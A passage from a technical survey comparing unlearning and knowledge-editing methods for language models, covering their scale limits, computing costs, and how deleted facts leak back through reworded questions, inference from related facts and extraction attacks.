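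The win rate in this table comes from an automated judge that compared the model's answers to general requests with the original model's, so 0.50 means equal quality. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Forget set: fill in the blank | Forget set: questions | Retained: questions | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before deletion | 91.0 | 78.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
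| Gradient difference | 22.3 | 22.1 | 40.4 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 0.47 |
| Refusal, plain training | 89.1 | 74.8 | 59.2 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, preference training | 48.2 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 0.20 |
| JensUn | 16.3 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 0.52 |

JensUn, their own method, trains the model to answer "No idea" but measures the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. The usual refusal loss pushes hardest at the start, when a refusal is still very unlikely. If the first refusal token has a probability $q$ of 0.001, the total size of the gradient on the token scores is $2(1-q)$, or about 2. With JensUn it is

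$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \approx 0.007$$

This gentle start gives the retain term time to take effect before the model has changed much.

Singh and colleagues then doubled the number of people to 20 without changing the settings, and forgetting became less complete. The model still got 20.4% of fill-in-the-blank items right, up from 16.3%, and 16.9% of questions, up from 6.1%. Retained knowledge and answer quality stayed about the same.

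The ten added people may have been harder to forget, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the forget set's size. New settings might also have closed the gap. Even 20 people is a small forget set compared with the tens of thousands of facts in Wiki-Latest.

### Poor training as a cause of failure

Fine-tuning has long been the weak baseline in editing papers. In Fang and colleagues' test with 2,000 facts, it got only 30% of the zsRE edits right in Llama 3, compared with 94% for AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues argue that such results come largely from how researchers train the baseline. In many editing papers, they train the model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next and never return. Ordinary training makes repeated passes through all the data.

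One test trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 zsRE facts in five groups of 200. After training fact by fact, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first. After repeated passes, it got at least 97% of every group right. Averaging the gradient over several facts at each step then reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. Training was also restricted to a small part of the model, which was one MLP output matrix in Llama-3-8B and one whole layer in Mistral-7B.

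The next table compares the resulting method with specialized editors on 3,000 successive zsRE edits. Each cell gives the percentage of successful edits, then the average score on five tests of general ability:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before editing | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
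| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| Localized fine-tuning | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Localized fine-tuning also remained effective at larger sizes. After 100,000 zsRE facts were edited in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 99.8% of the edits worked, and the model's ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used zsRE facts and three of the five ability tests to choose which part of each model to train. They also applied the edits successively, which suits MEMIT badly. Many of the answers learned through fine-tuning did not carry over to other prompts. On CounterFact in Qwen2.5-7B, only 12% of the fine-tuning edits worked when irrelevant text preceded the prompt, compared with 41% for MEMIT.

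Other papers support the basic point, though. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning with two small changes matches or outperforms specialized editors on large batches. One change is to compute the loss only on the new answer. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* gives an example of a baseline held back by its settings. LoRA training was tuned for 16 facts, and in most cases it got much worse on larger batches.

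The objection applies only partly to the Wiki-Latest comparison. Its gradient-based methods made passes through the whole forget set, so they avoided the worst mistake that Yang and colleagues describe. But in GPT2-XL, these methods updated far more of the model than one matrix or layer. Yang and colleagues dropped full-model training from their tests because it performed poorly and harmed general abilities.

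Fine-tuning to end-of-text (FT) is the baseline that could improve the most with better practice. A localized version might delete nearly as many facts with less damage. Gradient ascent would probably improve less, because its loss would still be unbounded.

Inserting 100,000 answers successfully doesn't prove that the same training can delete 100,000 facts. When the answers differ, the model has to learn to tell the questions apart. If every answer is the same, the model can reduce its loss by giving that answer to everything, and only retain data discourage this.

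### The largest sets tested

All of these experiments used research copies of openly available models. Qiu and colleagues list real-world implementation among the open difficulties of unlearning. The table includes the Wiki-Latest deletions for comparison, and "one batch" means that a single solve covers all the facts.

| Method | Task | Largest set | Model | Did the model stay usable? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
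| MEMIT, one batch | Insertion | 10,000 | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | Yes, with damage to neighboring facts |
| MEMIT, one batch | Deletion | 40,182 | GPT-J | Yes, but mathematics was untestable |
| LAW | Deletion | 40,182 | GPT-J | Yes, with slightly more damage than MEMIT |
| MEMIT, one fact at a time | Insertion | 2,000 | GPT-J | Mostly, but it lost many earlier edits after about 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit, batch editing | Insertion | 20,000 | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics survived only with self-generated text |
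| UltraEdit | Insertion | 100,000 (2 million without a test of general ability) | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | No, abilities fell sharply beyond 20,000 |
| Localized fine-tuning | Insertion | 100,000 | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to end-of-text | Deletion | 40,182 | GPT-J | Barely, with heavy damage |
| Gradient ascent, no retain term | Deletion | 40,182 | GPT-J | No |
| NPO, retain weight 12 | Deletion | 3,600 | Llama-2-7B | Yes |
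| Refusal fine-tuning | Deletion | at least 400 | Llama-2-7B | Mostly, but it refused some commonsense questions |
| JensUn | Deletion | 20 people | Phi-3 Mini | Yes, with some loss of related knowledge |

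## Measured and estimated computing cost

Closed-form methods can be slower or faster than gradient-based training. Meng and colleagues needed 7.44 hours to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, a closed-form method, and 0.48 hours to fine-tune one layer on the same number of facts. GROM, another closed-form method, took 0.3 minutes to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget the Harry Potter books, while NPO took 62.5 minutes. The main difference between the two closed-form methods is that MEMIT runs gradient descent for every fact and GROM does not.

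The cost of each approach has several parts:

| Approach | Part | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Estimating $KK^{\top}$ from ordinary text, once per model | Size of the text sample, edited layers |
| MEMIT | Finding a new value for each fact | Facts, optimization steps |
| MEMIT | Collecting keys | Facts, edited layers |
| MEMIT | Linear solve | Cube of the key's length, edited layers |
| Gradient-based | Training on the forget and retain sets | Tokens, passes through the data |
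| Gradient-based | Running the original model for comparison (NPO, DPO, KL term) | Tokens, passes through the data |
| Both | Trying other settings | Number of trials |

### MEMIT's running time

Finding the new values took 6.54 of MEMIT's 7.44 hours. The program handled one fact at a time, with 25 steps and an average of 2.35 seconds for each. Updating the six layers took the other 0.90 hours, and Meng and colleagues report that the matrix inversion required the most computation in this stage. Since no fact's new value depends on another's, a better program could process many facts in parallel. ROME, which took 12.29 hours, can't do this because each of its edits changes the model that the next one starts from.

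In a second, similar measurement, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports about 9 hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model. It attributes the shorter time to 16-bit arithmetic.

At 2.35 seconds per fact, finding values for the 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts stored in GPT-J would take about 26 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from 10,000 facts, but it is fairly safe because this part of the work is the same for every fact.

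The fine-tuning run was a lighter task by comparison, because it changed a single layer, took at most 25 steps and stopped early once the loss fell to 0.01. It took 0.48 hours, but it ruined the model's writing, so the result was not usable.

### The cost before the first edit

MEMIT's 7.44 hours do not include the time needed to estimate $KK^{\top}$. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the original procedure at 44 million tokens per edited layer. On one A6000 graphics card, this takes about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT2-XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B. All the edited layers together take 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama-2-7B. A first batch of 10,000 facts in GPT-J would therefore take around 43 hours, including the 36 hours before editing starts.

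All the estimates come from the unedited model, so one pass over the text could collect the keys for every layer at once. This would cut GPT-J's computing time from 36 hours to little more than 6.

Gupta and colleagues shrink the text sample instead. The matrix that MEMIT inverts needs at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Using that minimum made the edits worse, but twice as many tokens gave nearly the same results as 44 million in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum because its keys were strongly correlated. They recommend ten times the minimum for every model. For GPT-J that is 163,840 tokens, or 0.4% of the original number, and processing them at the same speed would take about 8 minutes for six layers.

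They tested batches of up to 1,024 insertions and did not check the model's performance on other tasks, so the saving from a small sample is less certain for a large deletion. A small sample gives a noisy estimate of which directions need protection. If ordinary keys spread equally in all directions, a standard result on random matrices implies that a sample of ten independent keys per dimension would give estimates of that spread (the eigenvalues) ranging from 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value. With two per dimension, the range would be 0.09 to 2.9. The linear solve would then treat some directions as needing almost no protection when they do need it. For a deletion of 40,000 facts, a larger sample would be worth the extra hours, which are needed only once per model.

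### ZeroUnlearn's hours

Lin and colleagues timed the closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn on Llama-3.2-3B. The singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation that finds the directions to remove, took less than 0.6 seconds even for 1,000 facts. The whole edit took far longer:

| Facts | Decomposition | Whole edit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | under 0.6 seconds | 0.04 hours |
| 1,000 | under 0.6 seconds | 3.35–3.82 hours |
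| 40,182 (linear extrapolation) | not estimated | about 135–153 hours |

Most of the time reportedly goes to extracting keys and values and editing the layers one by one. Total time grows almost in proportion to the number of facts, at 12 to 14 seconds per fact. Any fixed overhead must be small, because the run with 10 facts finished in under two and a half minutes.

The last row is an extrapolation, and there is little reason to expect that run to work, because the closed-form version could run out of output directions long before it deletes 40,182 facts. The timings exclude the gradient version, which Lin and colleagues use for large sets to avoid the $d^6$ operations of their exact solution.

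The rate is also slow for this kind of work, since MEMIT needed only 2.35 seconds per fact on a model twice the size. ZeroUnlearn's published procedure repeats the extraction for each edited layer, and Lin and colleagues edited three layers. The time works out to 4 to 5 seconds per fact for each layer, close to ROME's 4.4 seconds per edit. Extracting the values once for all three layers might save most of the time.

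### GROM's minutes

*GROM* has the widest set of timings, all on a single H100 graphics card and in minutes:

| Forget set | Model size | GROM | Gradient difference | SimNPO | NPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 TOFU pairs | 7 billion | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 400 TOFU pairs | 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| WMDP biology | 8 billion | 0.2 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| MUSE news | 7 billion | 0.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
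| MUSE books | 7 billion | 0.3 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 62.5 |

NPO took 1.6 times as long as GROM on 200 TOFU pairs and about 200 times as long on the Harry Potter books. GROM's speed advantage is therefore small for short lists of facts and very large for long texts.

The running times of the gradient-based methods mostly follow from the amount of computation. Gradient ascent without retain data took 18.0 minutes on the news articles, and adding an equal amount of retain data almost exactly doubled that. NPO also runs the original model on the forget set, which should add a sixth to the computation for gradient difference. In four of the five tests, it added 18% to 21% to the running time. The original model's probabilities never change, so computing them once and storing them would remove most of this extra time.

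The exception is the test on 400 pairs, where NPO took 4.6 times as long as gradient difference. Running the original model can't explain that gap, and SimNPO, which doesn't use it, was also slow. The training recipes probably differed, so they partly explain why GROM took 0.5 minutes and NPO took 3.7. Gradient difference took only 0.8 minutes, though it produced little forgetting.

### What a fixed sample of keys leaves out

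GROM's running time doesn't grow with the forget set because it samples a fixed number of keys. *GROM* attributes the running time to model size and the number of edited layers, but these can't fully explain it. In two models of the same size, unlearning 200 TOFU pairs took six times as long as unlearning the Harry Potter books, with only one and a half times as many edited layers.

The sampling matters more as the forget set grows. Suppose the limit is 20,000 keys (an invented figure) and each fact has five answer tokens. The 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts would then supply about 200,000 keys, and GROM would use a tenth of them. The chance that a given fact contributes no key at all is

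$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

More than half the facts would have no direct effect on the weight change. The model might still lose some of them, those whose keys resemble keys in the sample. A novel repeats the same names and places, so a sample can represent the rest quite well. A list of unrelated people's addresses has much less overlap. GROM's formula for auditing a deletion request would also give an influence of exactly zero for a person whose facts were all left out of the sample.

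GROM doesn't need to sample this heavily. The matrix it inverts stays the same size regardless of the number of keys, which can be added in batches. With keys of 14,336 entries, as in Llama-3-8B, adding 200,000 of them takes about $8\times10^{13}$ operations per layer, or a second or two on an H100. The model also has to process every sentence, but this takes much less compute than training. A deletion of 40,000 facts could therefore cover all of them, though the compute required grows with the number of facts.

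### Why the same methods take seconds or hours

*GROM* also timed the older editors. MEMIT took 0.5 minutes for 400 facts in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.7 minutes for 200 facts in the 7-billion-parameter model. ZeroUnlearn took 0.6 minutes for the same 200 facts, or 0.18 seconds per fact. ZeroUnlearn took about 70 times as long per fact in Lin and colleagues' own test, which used a smaller model.

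The appendix on timing explains only part of this gap. All times exclude loading the model, preparing the data and testing the result. For gradient-based methods, the measured time runs from the start of training to the last step. For GROM, it covers collecting keys, solving the equations and writing the new weights. The appendix gives no separate rule for MEMIT, AlphaEdit or ZeroUnlearn, so it is unclear whether their times include the search for new values. Their protected keys also came from the retain data, which avoids the long pass over Wikipedia.

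MEMIT took less than half as long as GROM on the 200 pairs, which is one reason to suspect that the timing left out the search, although GROM does collect more keys per fact. If the program had run 25 steps on one fact at a time, each step would have taken about 8 milliseconds, compared with 94 in Meng and colleagues' run on a model of similar size. A newer graphics card is unlikely to account for all of that difference, but processing many facts in parallel might, so the short times don't prove that the search was left out. They are a poor basis for predicting how long MEMIT would take on 40,000 facts.

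### An estimate for 40,000 facts

Counting operations makes it possible to compare methods despite differences in hardware and programming. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six, because working backward through the model takes two more and computing the weight changes takes another two. MEMIT's search for values doesn't compute weight changes, so it takes about four.

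Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 40,000 facts stated in sentences of 20 tokens. Suppose MEMIT takes 25 steps per fact and uses six versions of each prompt with different prefixes, 120 tokens in all. The search for values then costs

$$40{,}000 \times 25 \times 120 \times 4 \times (8\times10^{9}) \approx 3.8\times10^{18}$$

Suppose NPO makes ten passes through the facts, with an equal amount of retain data. For each forget-set token, it spends six operations per parameter on training, six on the matching retain token and two on the original model:

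$$40{,}000 \times 10 \times 20 \times 14 \times (8\times10^{9}) \approx 9.0\times10^{17}$$

MEMIT's search for values would thus take about as much computation as 43 passes of NPO. The next table adds the other parts, assuming five edited layers. The times assume $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly the speed implied by GROM's timing of gradient ascent on the news articles.

| Method and part | Operations | Estimated time on an H100 |
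|---|---:|---:|
| MEMIT: $KK^{\top}$ from 44 million tokens per layer | $3.5\times10^{18}$ | 2.4 hours |
| MEMIT: $KK^{\top}$ from the reduced sample | $1.1\times10^{16}$ | 29 seconds |
| MEMIT: new values | $3.8\times10^{18}$ | 2.7 hours |
| MEMIT: keys | $3.8\times10^{17}$ | 16 minutes |
| MEMIT: linear solves | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | seconds |
| Gradient ascent, ten passes | $3.8\times10^{17}$ | 16 minutes |
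| NPO with retain data, ten passes | $9.0\times10^{17}$ | 37 minutes |
| GROM with every fact included | $1.3\times10^{17}$ | 5 minutes |

The linear solves are a negligible part of the total. The inversion was slow in Meng and colleagues' run, but the number of operations suggests that the program or the hardware caused this.

Real runs would take longer than these times, since short sentences rarely use a graphics card's full capacity. At the speed of Meng and colleagues' one-at-a-time program, adjusted for model size, the search for values would take 35 hours instead of 2.7.

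Whether MEMIT or NPO needs less computation also depends on the assumptions. With one version of each prompt instead of six, MEMIT's search for values would take $6.4\times10^{17}$ operations, fewer than NPO's ten passes take, but removing the prefixes could make the deletion less reliable. LoRA would reduce the computation for training by up to a third, because most of the weights would stay fixed.

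GROM's lead is more secure. It needs no backward passes, and in this estimate it takes about a seventh as much computation as NPO even when it uses every fact. The comparison covers only computation, and nobody has shown that GROM can delete 40,000 facts well.

### Tuning and memory

Published running times usually cover one successful run, but finding good settings takes several. MEMIT has an advantage here because its new values don't depend on $\lambda$, the weight on ordinary keys. An experimenter can store them and repeat only the last stage. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, each further setting of $\lambda$ would take 0.90 hours instead of 7.44. NPO needs a complete training run for each new learning rate.

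In the estimate for 40,000 facts, MEMIT with the reduced text sample takes less total compute than NPO if the experimenter tries eight or more settings of $\lambda$. This holds only for $\lambda$, since changing the last edited layer, for example, requires finding all the values again.

Tuning takes the least computing time with GROM. Its sensitivity test on 400 TOFU pairs covers 23 settings, which would take about 12 minutes at 0.5 minutes each. The same number of NPO runs would take 85 minutes. Testing each resulting model adds to both totals and may well take longer than the edit.

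Closed-form methods also need less memory than full training. ZeroUnlearn used 14.9 to 17.4 gigabytes on the 3-billion-parameter model, and its memory use rose little between 10 and 1,000 facts. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and one matrix of key products adds about 0.8. Training all its weights with AdamW typically requires 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. NPO's second copy of the model would add another 16. LoRA removes most of this difference, and switching off its add-on matrices restores the original model, so NPO needs no second copy.

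## What leaks when deleted facts are asked for in other words

Deleting a fact is of little use if the model still recalls it when the question is reworded. In the largest test, on 5,702 CounterFact facts, GPT-J kept about half of its recall on reworded questions after deletion with MEMIT, and a little under a third after deletion with LAW. Nobody has run the same test on a gradient-based method at that size.

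### Results under rewording

Wang and colleagues ran the four largest tests in the table below, Lin and colleagues ran the four on 1,000 facts, and *GROM* reports the one on 50. *Editing as Unlearning* reports the smallest, in which GPT-4 reworded 40 real-world questions. Each pair of numbers gives the scores after deletion, first for the original question and then for the reworded one. The untouched model's score is for reworded questions only.

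| Facts deleted | Collection and model | Untouched model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Other methods |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5,702 | CounterFact, GPT-J | 50.6 | 20.6 → 26.2 | – | LAW: 3.1 or 8.6 → 14.9 |
| 3,680 | CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 46.3 | 19.3 → 19.6 | – | LAW: 10.9 → 12.7 |
| 1,951 | zsRE, GPT-J | 69.7 | 5.5 → 2.3 | – | LAW: 0.0 or 4.5 → 0.4 |
| 1,212 | zsRE, GPT2-XL | 67.9 | 4.6 → 7.1 | – | LAW: 0.5 → 1.4 |
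| 1,000 | CounterFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5 | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.5 → 2.9 | ZeroUnlearn, gradient version: 0.0 → 2.3 |
| 1,000 | CounterFact, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6 | 13.8 → 14.5 | 1.4 → 10.2 | ZeroUnlearn, gradient version: 0.0 → 5.1 |
| 1,000 | CounterFact, Qwen3-4B | 12.9 | 0.7 → 4.5 | 0.4 → 3.3 | ZeroUnlearn, gradient version: 0.4 → 3.0 |
| 1,000 | zsRE, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 34.6 → 34.2 | 33.5 → 33.1 | ZeroUnlearn, gradient version: 31.4 → 31.5; fine-tuning to a new answer: 20.4 → 19.7 |
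| 50 | zsRE, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 35.2 → 34.6 | 34.1 → 34.2 | ZeroUnlearn: 32.7 → 32.4; GROM: 4.1 → 3.8 |
| 40 | Real-world questions, Llama-2-7B | not reported | collapsed | 8 → 14 | WISE: 28 → 46; gradient difference: 30 → 42; refusal fine-tuning: 36 → 52 |

The experiments use different scores, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Wang and colleagues count the facts the model still gives, and the last row is ROUGE-1 recall times 100.

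The table leaves out the scores of collapsed models because their near-zero leakage would put them at the top. On the 40 real-world questions, MEMIT, ROME, gradient ascent and its KL version all scored 0.00 or 0.01 under rewording, but only because they had wrecked the model. The same is true of gradient ascent and fine-tuning to a new answer on 1,000 CounterFact facts. The table also leaves out ROME and NPO from Lin and colleagues' tests because they barely changed the models.

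The raw scores hide part of the leakage because rewordings are harder for untouched models too. GPT-J gave all 5,702 CounterFact facts under the original wording but only 50.6% under the new one. The 26.2% left after MEMIT is therefore 52% of what the model had to lose, and LAW's 14.9% is 29%. The next table makes the same division for all the CounterFact tests:

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | LAW | ZeroUnlearn, gradient version |
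|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J | 21% → 52% | – | 3% or 9% → 29% | – |
| GPT2-XL | 19% → 42% | – | 11% → 28% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% → 25% | 2% → 13% | – | 0% → 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62% → 74% | 6% → 52% | – | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% → 35% | 3% → 26% | – | 3% → 23% |

These shares are approximate because an edit can also lead the model to answer a reworded question that it missed before. The surviving share still rose in every case. In Llama-3.2-3B, AlphaEdit had seemed about ten times as thorough as MEMIT under the original wording, but it lost most of that lead when the questions were reworded.

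The zsRE results look different. GPT-J kept 3% of its recall on reworded prompts after MEMIT and less than 1% after LAW. If the reworded prompts still end with "Answer:", LAW's keys would change little. That could explain LAW's low figure but not MEMIT's, because MEMIT takes its keys from the subject. In Lin and colleagues' zsRE tests, rewording made almost no difference, but the editing methods had removed little even with the original wording.

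Lin and colleagues also report two different scores for ZeroUnlearn on reworded questions about 50 zsRE facts in Llama-3.2-3B. The score is 27.5 in one table and 31.3 in another, although both tables give 27.9 for the original wording. The untouched model scores about 32, so if the higher figure is correct, ZeroUnlearn barely lowered the score on reworded questions.

LAW's two sets of results for GPT-J conflict. Under the original wording, GPT-J still gave 4.5% of the zsRE facts in one set but 0.0% in the main table. Under another wording, it gave 0.4%. A drop from 4.5% to 0.4% would be unlikely. MEMIT's score also fell, but only from 5.5% to 2.3%. The 0.4% fits better with the main table's 0.0%, so those two scores may well come from the same edited model.

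Someone who wants a deleted fact can try both the original wording and a rewording. Assuming one rewording per CounterFact fact, between 26% and 47% of the facts could still be retrieved from GPT-J after MEMIT with at least one of the two, depending on how many facts survived under both. For LAW, the range is 15% to 18% using the main table's figure and 15% to 24% using the appendix's.

Wang and colleagues did not reword the Wiki-Latest prompts. If facts leaked at the same rates as on CounterFact, rewording would still recover about 10,500 of GPT-J's 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts after MEMIT and about 6,000 after LAW. These estimates are probably too low, because both methods left a larger share of facts recoverable on Wiki-Latest than on CounterFact when the prompts kept their original wording.

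### Why a new wording gets past an edit

LAW takes each fact's key from the end of one prompt, so "ChatGPT is developed by" and "The company behind ChatGPT is" produce different keys. LAW fits the weight change to the first key, so the change affects the second only to the extent that the two keys are similar.

MEMIT is less exposed to this problem because its key changes only when the text before the subject changes, as in "The home of James Gobbo is in". Averaging over random prefixes only partly helps in such cases. The old answer can return even when the key is identical, because MEMIT searches for a new value that produces the end-of-text marker after one prompt, and the later layers may combine that value differently with other words.

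Protecting ordinary text can make the leakage worse. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit targets the key $(3,0)$. Suppose that a rewording produces the key $(2.4,\ 1.8)$, which has the same length but leans toward the ordinary keys along $(1,1)$:

| Protection of ordinary keys | Original wording: output moves | Reworded: output moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Even in all directions ($KK^{\top} = I$) | 90% | 72% |
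| MEMIT, keys mostly along (1,1) | 83% | 27% |
| AlphaEdit, keys exactly along (1,1) | 82% | 16% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit steer the change away from the direction of ordinary text. The reworded question lies partly in that direction, so it gets less than the full change. Under either method, a rewording that pointed partly the opposite way would get more than the full change. The example therefore shows how leakage can arise, but not how much to expect.

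Lin and colleagues' CounterFact results fit this link between protection and leakage. In all three models, MEMIT leaked the most under rewording and damaged neighboring facts the least. ZeroUnlearn's gradient version leaked the least and did the most damage, and AlphaEdit fell between them on both measures. Edits that affect rewordings of a question apparently tend to affect neighboring facts too. Some of the difference between these methods may therefore come from edit strength, which the experimenter could adjust.

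GRACE, an editing method that stores its changes in a separate lookup table of keys and values, is an extreme case of an edit tied to one wording. On the 40 real-world questions, it scored 0.65 with the original wording and 0.80 with the new one. The untouched model scored 0.82 on the original questions, so GRACE had almost no effect on the rewordings.

On 50 zsRE facts, GROM reduced the score on reworded questions from 36.8 to 3.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.2 to 4.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. For this test, it changed only each model's final matrix. Every answer passes through that matrix however the question is worded, so it is a natural place to block an answer.

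GROM may also block the answer where it is still wanted. If the edit suppresses "Toorak" after almost any prompt, the model can no longer answer where another resident of Toorak lives. zsRE's unrelated control questions would rarely reveal this. CounterFact's neighboring subjects would be a much better check, but *GROM* does not report this test on CounterFact. It also includes no gradient-based competitor on zsRE.

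### Leakage from 10 to 1,000 facts

Lin and colleagues varied only the number of facts in one experiment, which used the closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn on CounterFact in Llama-3.2-3B:

| Facts deleted | Original wording | Reworded | Neighboring facts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.2 |

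The results for 10 facts vary a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 5.1 for the reworded score. The trend is clearer from 50 facts upward. Forgetting gets worse under both wordings, but faster under the original one, so the gap shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.7. A larger deletion can therefore leave more facts in place under every wording without adding to the leakage caused by rewording.

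When 1,000 facts were deleted, the gradient version leaked 5.1 points on reworded questions, compared with 8.5 for the closed-form version, and did about the same damage to neighboring facts. The two versions have nearly the same objectives, so the difference probably comes from the multiplicative edit, which suits small forget sets better, rather than from a general advantage of gradient descent.

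### Deleting several wordings at once

Gradient-based methods have a simple remedy, which is to train on several wordings of each fact. With $m$ wordings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of one question, the forgetting loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x_j)$$

An update that helps with only one wording reduces this loss less than an update that helps with all of them. However, each pass through the forget set takes up to $m$ times as much computation.

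The strictest test of gradient-based methods under rewording is Singh and colleagues' experiment on ten famous people, which required the model to fail on every version of a question. The forget set consisted of whole paragraphs, so the same fact could appear in more than one phrasing. JensUn left 6.1% of the questions answerable, but plain refusal training left 74.8%, so varied text isn't enough without a suitable loss. These figures don't show how much the varied phrasing contributed to JensUn's result.

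Closed-form methods can include more wordings too, but each new key uses some of the linear system's capacity. With five wordings per fact, LAW would have 28,510 keys for the CounterFact facts in GPT-J, which exceeds the key dimension of 16,384. Wiki-Latest would require 200,910 keys, about 12 times the dimension. Rewordings of one question should have similar keys, so they would need less capacity than the same number of unrelated facts. MEMIT could instead keep one key per fact and search for a value that produces the empty answer across several prompts.

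*Editing as Unlearning* improves the replacement answer by having the model write its own refusal for each question. The refusal mentions what the question asks about, such as "I don't know the capital city of Singapore". With these refusals as the new answers, AlphaEdit and WISE both produced more forgetting on reworded questions than with refusals drawn at random from a standard list. The paper suggests that the tailored refusals help the model learn to connect each question with its refusal. It tested them only with AlphaEdit and WISE, but gradient-based refusal training might also benefit.

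### Facts the model has just learned

Low scores on reworded questions can be misleading when the model has only just learned the facts. *Editing as Unlearning* also reworded 40 of the PISTOL questions about invented contracts. GRACE failed to remove anything from Llama-2-7B in this test, and the model scored 1.00 on the original questions but only 0.22 on the reworded ones. The model had apparently learned during fine-tuning to answer the contract questions mainly in their original wording.

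GRACE can therefore stand in for the untouched model, whose score on the reworded questions the paper doesn't report. Gradient difference scored 0.22 on the original questions, which is 22% of the original recall, and 0.09 on the rewordings, which is 41% of GRACE's 0.22. The rewordings leaked proportionally more, as they did on CounterFact, although their raw score was lower.

The 41% is a rough figure because it comes from only 40 questions and some wrong answers overlap with right ones by chance. Still, a method can appear robust on PISTOL just because the model never learned the facts in any other form. TOFU could have the same problem, since the experimenter also teaches the model those facts shortly before the deletion. Facts from a model's original training are a better test of leakage because they usually appeared there in many phrasings.

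### Inference from related facts

A reworded question still asks for the deleted fact itself, but a person may also be able to work that fact out from others the model has kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but kept the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

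They describe a model's knowledge as a graph of triples, each with a level of confidence. Let $G$ be this graph after unlearning, and let $f(G,e)$ measure how strongly its contents support the deleted fact $e$. Unlearning succeeds at level $\gamma$ if

$$f(G,e) \le \gamma$$

The usual test is a special case in which $G$ contains only the deleted fact. Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so Wei and colleagues examine only the facts near the target, using a public knowledge base as a guide. They then use a strong language model to judge whether those facts are enough to infer the deleted one, and human experts check a sample of its judgments.

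One study tested existing unlearning methods on facts from large encyclopedic collections. Related facts often made the target fact recoverable even when it seemed to be gone, and facts that the model held with low confidence also contributed. The study concludes that current tests overestimate how well unlearning works.

The judge is a weak point in this design. A strong language model already encodes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so it may rate the evidence as more convincing than a person who didn't know the fact would. Comparing its ratings with those of human experts helps only if the experts don't know the answer. The threshold for counting a related fact as known is also low, since a model probability of only about one half is enough.

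Whether such an inference counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the deletion. A model that had never seen the sentence "Mount Fuji is a volcano" could still infer that from the mountain's crater, so MUSE's definition allows an unlearned model to do so too. Someone who wants to stop a model from revealing a home address or a weapons recipe needs the stricter standard, which also rules out inference. They would have to delete the supporting facts as well, which enlarges the forget set and removes knowledge that other users need.

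The stricter standard also conflicts with specificity. An edit that removes only one fact leaves every supporting fact in place, so the most precise method could leak the most by inference. This applies to both closed-form and gradient-based deletion, and neither has been tested for it on Wiki-Latest. The forget set there often contains several facts about the same subject, so deleting them may remove some of the supporting facts by accident.

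### Extraction from edited models

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried to recover facts deleted by model editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They recovered facts that ROME had deleted from GPT-J up to 38% of the time. One of their attacks used reworded prompts, and they also found traces of deleted answers in the model's hidden states. They proposed several defenses, but none worked against every kind of attack.

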